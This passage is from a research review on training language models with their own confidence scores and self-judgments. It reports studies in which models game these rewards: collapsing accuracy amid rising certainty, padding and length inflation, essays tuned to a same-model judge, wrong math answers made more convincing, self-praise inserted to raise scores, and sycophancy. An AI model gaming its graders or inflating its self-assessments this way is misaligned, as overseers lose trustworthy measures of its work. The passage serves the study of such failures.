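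Self-certainty is also an average, so it is unclear why it held up better. One possible reason is that average log-probability and negative entropy both reach their maximum, zero, when the model gives every next token a probability of one, as happens when it repeats text in a loop. Self-certainty has no maximum and depends mostly on the many tokens the model is unlikely to write, so the most predictable text need not have the highest score. He and colleagues could not extend their sketch of a general sharpening proof to self-certainty because a more probable response doesn't always score higher.

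Varying the number of responses per problem hardly affected training on self-certainty, but He and colleagues also saw little improvement in any of those runs. Training may have looked stable only because this reward changes the policy slowly, in which case longer runs could still make the model worse.

### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues tested whether confidence rewards can correct a model's mistakes by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems. Each run made 100 passes over one problem, with eight responses per pass and average log-probability as the reward. They tracked the model's greedy answer throughout.

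Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only 3 of the 25 problems. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its answer, whether right or wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct. It usually was on the two problems that improved, even though the greedy answer started out wrong.

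Training on mistakes can still help the model solve other problems. In a second experiment, He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one alone. In every case, the model began to solve the two problems that had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment. Those two were already known to be easy to correct, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens. It is consistent with the evidence from majority voting that an update on one problem can change the leading answer to another.

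### Rising certainty and zero accuracy

Lu and colleagues ran Intuitor for longer and saw a much more severe failure. With Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between updates 30 and 80, while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0 between updates 20 and 40, and accuracy again fell to zero. In both runs, the model clearly overoptimized a score that came from the current policy, not a frozen copy.

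In another comparison in the same paper, Intuitor's accuracy fell less, from 69.7% to 62.7%. Lu and colleagues used a peak learning rate three times as high as He and colleagues did, which may partly explain why He and colleagues saw a slow decline instead of a collapse. Unfinished answers may also account for some of the zeros, since the one response that Lu and colleagues print from a late Intuitor model is 3,641 tokens long and the training limit was 3,072.

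That response also contains an error. Asked about the proper divisors of 284, the model calculates that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but then repeatedly lists and "confirms" the divisors without including 142. The response's average self-certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7 for a correct response from an earlier stage of training. The repeated checks did not lower the score because they were easy to predict.

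Lu and colleagues suspected that averaging self-certainty over a whole response loses too much information, so they ranked the tokens in each response by self-certainty and computed the reward from only part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth of the tokens produced fast gains followed by a steep fall. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the gains, and accuracy ended near 60%.

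### Rewarding broader support

Their remedy, selective internal feedback, compares whole rankings instead of averages:

1. For each response, sort the tokens by self-certainty and take ten windows of 100 tokens, spaced evenly from the top of the ranking to the bottom.
2. Count one response as beating another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. Give a reward of one to a response that beats at least three-quarters of the others, and zero to the rest.
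4. Leave out responses shorter than 550 tokens, and skip any problem on which all the rewards are equal.

With eight eligible responses, a response must beat six of the other seven. The table shows average accuracy in percent on 12 math and science tests after one pass through the MATH problems. Lu and colleagues used labeled problems to pick the best checkpoint for the other methods, but the figures for selective feedback come from the end of training.

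| Training reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Self-certainty | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Selective feedback | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| True answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

Selective feedback outperformed plain self-certainty on all three models. It also outperformed training on true answers on both Qwen models, which is surprising because it doesn't use those answers. This may mean that 115 updates were too few for training on true answers to reach its potential.

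Simpler changes did not prevent collapse. Giving a reward of one to the two most certain of eight responses raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy to 75.9%, but it then fell to 6.1%. With 40% of the responses discarded at random, final accuracy was 15.1%. The benefit therefore doesn't come just from using a yes-or-no reward or fewer responses, although Lu and colleagues ran each variant only once.

The new reward, as defined, can still favor a response padded with filler. Suppose one response is a copy of another 1,000-token response with 1,000 tokens of filler added, and the model is more certain of every filler token than of anything in the original. The padded copy wins nine windows and ties the last, which contains the same 100 least certain tokens, so it counts as the better response. The model had not visibly learned to pad its responses after 115 updates, but accuracy on its training responses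 had fallen from 75.2% in the middle of the run to 71.1% at the end. Some of the voting runs by He and colleagues lasted around 1,000 updates before they collapsed, so 115 updates are too few to show whether selective feedback prevents collapse or delays it.

### From small models to larger ones

Most of these models have between one and four billion parameters, but the early gains also appeared in the largest, which have 14 billion, under the revised settings. On MATH-500, training with self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-14B from 67.4% to 77.0%, compared with 75.8% when trained with true answers, and raised Qwen3-14B from 79.4% to 83.4%. Zhao and colleagues describe these runs as a first, untuned trial, and the runs do not establish how long the gains would last.

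Larger models might collapse sooner. When He and colleagues trained models with majority-vote rewards, Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed about 40 updates before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. They suggest that larger models fit errors in the reward faster. These results are a reason for caution, but they cover only two pairs of models and a reward based on majority vote instead of token-level confidence, so they can't be extrapolated to models many times larger.

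The incentives to shorten or pad responses follow from the formulas, so they are more likely to carry over to large models than the timing is. Whether a large model learns these shortcuts before its reasoning improves depends on the learning rate, the penalty, the prompt and its initial behavior, all of which affected the small models. Some of the early gains came from fixing formatting errors, and commercial models probably have fewer of these left because they have had extensive instruction tuning.

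Evidence on open-ended writing is thin. With GPT-4.1 judging general responses, Qwen2.5-14B's win rate rose from 8.5% to 20.6% after training on self-certainty, but a judge model's ratings also depend on style. None of the four papers tests prompts in which a user states a false belief. If preference training has already made agreement with the user more probable, rewarding likelihood would tend to increase it further. Unlike training for truthful stated confidence, these rewards can't penalize confident mistakes because they don't use correct answers.

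## Refining and training a model against its own written judgments

A model can also assess a response in writing, with a critique and a score. Unlike token-level confidence, a written judgment can apply stated standards such as accuracy or clarity. However, length, tone and polish can affect the score, as they can with P(True) and stated confidence. Developers feed the critique back so that the model revises its response, or they train the model on the scores.

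### Revising essays for a judge that is the same model

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) were the first to show clearly that a model can overoptimize its own judgments without any change to its parameters. They call this in-context reward hacking.

The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, prompted as a judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on qualities such as grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested improvements. The same model, prompted as an author, then revised the essay, and the two roles alternated for five rounds. Each role saw either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. Three human graders scored each essay using the same rubric, and no grader saw two essays from the same sequence.

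GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. As GPT-3.5 revised the essays, its scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both kept rising. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and human scores for its later essays went up.

When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the revision history, not simply from using a language model as a judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, but 23 essays per combination are too few to rule out a gap.

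One sequence in Pan and colleagues' paper shows how this can happen. The judge's feedback included a question about how a student's experience had shaped a "broader leadership philosophy". After the author added a sentence calling the experience "the foundation of my leadership philosophy", the judge's score for depth rose from 8 to 9. Over five judgments, the average score across the rubric rose from 5.8 to 8.6.

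*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar failure in a system that refines prompts automatically. The judge favored certain keywords, so the system rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of them.

### Self-bias over ten rounds

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, define self-bias as the average amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the true score. They tested six models on translation, math and a writing task. Translation scores ranged from −25 to 0, with one point deducted for each minor error and five for each major one. The table shows self-bias in Yoruba-to-English translations, using a human rater's scores as the true scores.

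| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations did not measurably improve, although only one person rated them, using 50 examples per model at each stage. The procedure encourages self-bias through the optimizer's curse, because the model keeps a revision only if it gives that revision a higher score.

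In one example, GPT-4 mistranslated a sentence about four-month-old mice as one about "four rats". Two revisions failed to correct this error and changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". The human score stayed at −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0. Automatic measures of fluency and understandability also rose over the rounds, so the models were improving style but not accuracy.

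Revision was more useful when the model could check its work word by word. On a task that required a text to include about 30 given words, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included them all rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round. GPT-3.5's own estimate of that share rose much faster.

Self-bias also grows when a model picks among its own samples. For LLaMA2-7B, it rose from 8.8 with a single translation to 20.9 when the model picked the one it scored highest out of 32.

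Xu and colleagues propose larger models and accurate outside feedback as remedies for self-bias. Self-bias leveled off after five rounds in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 but kept growing in the two smaller versions. Feedback from a separate model reduced self-bias and improved the translations. However, that model had access to a correct reference translation, which would not exist for new text.

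### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, turned self-judgment into a training loop. They started with Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on human-written responses and on examples of how to judge. Each round then had four steps:

1. The model writes four responses to a new prompt.
2. It scores each response out of five, three times, and averages the scores.
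3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

The trained model writes and judges the responses in the next round. The win rates in the table are based on GPT-4's judgments, and the last column shows how often the model ranked two responses in the same order as people did.

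| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

Responses more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 tends to favor longer, more detailed ones, so the win rates probably overstate the improvement. Yuan and colleagues also compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and the later models did better. That supports a real gain, but length can sway people too. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

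The scoring instructions may explain some of the growth. A response earned the fourth point for being comprehensive, well organized and written in the voice of an AI assistant, and the fifth for also being engaging and expert. A longer, more polished response could earn these points without being more accurate.

### Controlling length while the judge changes

Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, added a length rule. If S₁ and S₀ are the highest and lowest scores among the responses to a prompt, the preferred response is the shortest one that scores at least

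S₁ − ρ(S₁ − S₀),

where ρ is a number that the developer chooses. The rejected response is the longest one that scores within the same distance of S₀. If scores run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, a short response scoring 4.3 wins over a long one scoring 5.

After four rounds with this rule, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses averaged 2,003 characters, compared with 2,212 when the last round omitted it. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. In a test of ordinary self-rewarding, raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 in the last round lowered the unadjusted win rate from 36.1% to 32.0% but slightly raised the adjusted one, so some of GPT-4's preference had been for length.

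A model that judges its own responses with a length rule can also compete with a reward model. When Wu and colleagues used a 34-billion-parameter reward model to choose the pairs in the first round, the adjusted win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for self-judgment. They suspect the reward model's length bias caused the gap.

Wu and colleagues also trained the model as a judge. It compared two of its own judgments of the same response and learned from the one it preferred. This improved agreement with GPT-4's judgments, but the model soon came to prefer whichever judgment gave the higher score, doing so 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. Wu and colleagues trained the model as a judge only in the first two of the four rounds.

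### Wrong answers that become more convincing

The strongest recent evidence of gaming comes from math, where researchers can check the judge against the correct answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its GSM8K answers, using a format that suppressed reasoning and kept accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

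A more lenient judge could have caused this, so Zhou also showed the answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a subset of questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The answers themselves had become more convincing, even though the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before. They also fooled judges from other model families. Training on correct answers instead of the model's verdicts did not produce this inflation.

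The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy is

(1 − a)f − am,

where a is accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m is the share of right answers it rejects. The gap can never exceed 1 − a, so a policy that is usually right has little to gain from fooling the judge. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only 8.6 points.

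Gaming does not always occur, even when it is possible. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in only three of five runs. Responses grew longer in those three runs, unlike in the Qwen experiment.

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write its own answer before assessing a response. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recompute the answer. In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the response. Used as a training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though accuracy stayed flat. In effect, this replaces the judge's opinion of the text with a check that two answers agree, much like a vote. It needs answers that a program can compare and a judge that can solve the problem, and it fails when judge and policy make the same mistake.

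*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied frozen judges of different sizes. The table shows what percentage of answers to held-out GSM8K questions the judge accepted and what percentage were correct, before and after 150 updates. The policy was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the first row comes closest to self-judgment.

| Source of the reward | Accepted | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 78, then 99 | 61, then 43 |
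| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 69, then 90 | 61, then 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 66, then 78 | 61, then 61 |
| Correct answers | No judge | 61, then 65 |

Larger judges of the same family were harder to fool, but none of them produced a clear gain in accuracy. In one response that the largest judge accepted, every step is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

### Judging by rubric

Dividing a judgment into specific criteria leaves less room for general impressions. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen3-32B on medical questions from HealthBench, each with an average of about 11 criteria written by physicians. The model checked its own responses against each criterion. Its score on harder questions outside the training set, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.147 to as much as 0.500, compared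 with 0.462 for GPT-5.

Because a different model graded the final responses, this is good evidence that self-judgment can produce real gains, but it does not rule out all gaming. Responses grew to the 6,144-token limit and became less concise, clear and readable. A longer response has more chances to satisfy the criteria, whichever model checks them. The reward also did not come entirely from the model, because it relied on physicians' criteria.

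*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) removes that help by having the model write the criteria for judging its own reasoning. Training on these criteria alone steadily improved accuracy, while training on random scores did not, so the self-written criteria carried useful information.

Self-judgment can also supplement another reward. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent's judgments of its own steps added a small amount to a reward for completing the task, which limits what the agent can gain by judging itself too favorably. Its accuracy at identifying its own problematic steps rose from 72.6% to 90.1% in 50 updates. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a policy can learn to raise a judge's score by inserting praise of its own output. Part of the reward therefore comes from fixed rules, such as checks for an exact match, which this praise doesn't affect.

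### Frozen and moving judges

A frozen judge is a fixed model, such as a copy of the policy from before training, while a moving judge is the current policy and changes with every update. If a frozen judge rewards flattering phrases, it will do so throughout training, and the policy can keep exploiting that weakness. Training may correct the same weakness in a moving judge or make it worse.

If a judge that changes during training becomes equally lenient toward every response, the effect mostly cancels, as it does when a model ranks its own samples, but a growing preference for flattery does not cancel. Suppose 10% of responses are flattering, and flattery adds β to the score, where β is the weight of the penalty on distance from the latest policy. Each round then multiplies the odds of flattery by e, about 2.7, according to the formula for the ideal trained policy.

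| Judge | Bonus for flattery in three rounds | Flattering responses afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | β, β, β | 69% |
| Moving, bias halves each round | β, β/2, β/4 | 39% |
| Moving, bias grows by half each round | β, 1.5β, 2.25β | 93% |

Even a judge that is quickly losing its bias makes flattery more common, because any positive bonus still rewards it.

A judge that changes during training also makes progress harder to measure, since its scores can rise because the responses improved or because its standards fell. Zhou's frozen copy distinguishes between the two, but it can also give high scores to bad responses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger model from another family every 20 updates. A constant gap may only mean that one judge gives higher scores overall, while a widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the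 training judge.

Direct comparisons of frozen and moving judges are inconclusive. In the medical experiment, the model scored 0.446 when trained with a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B as the judge, and 0.486 or 0.500 with the moving judge, depending on the judge's sampling temperature. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct describe what each of its responses lacked, and rewarded responses whose embeddings were close to those of the critiques. The model won 52.0% of comparisons with its original version after training with a frozen judge, and 51.3% after training with a moving one. Neither figure was significantly better than the 50.1% from ordinary numerical ratings.

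Neither comparison measured whether the model became more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Language models acting as judges often favor sycophantic responses, so both kinds of judge could reward sycophancy from the first update.
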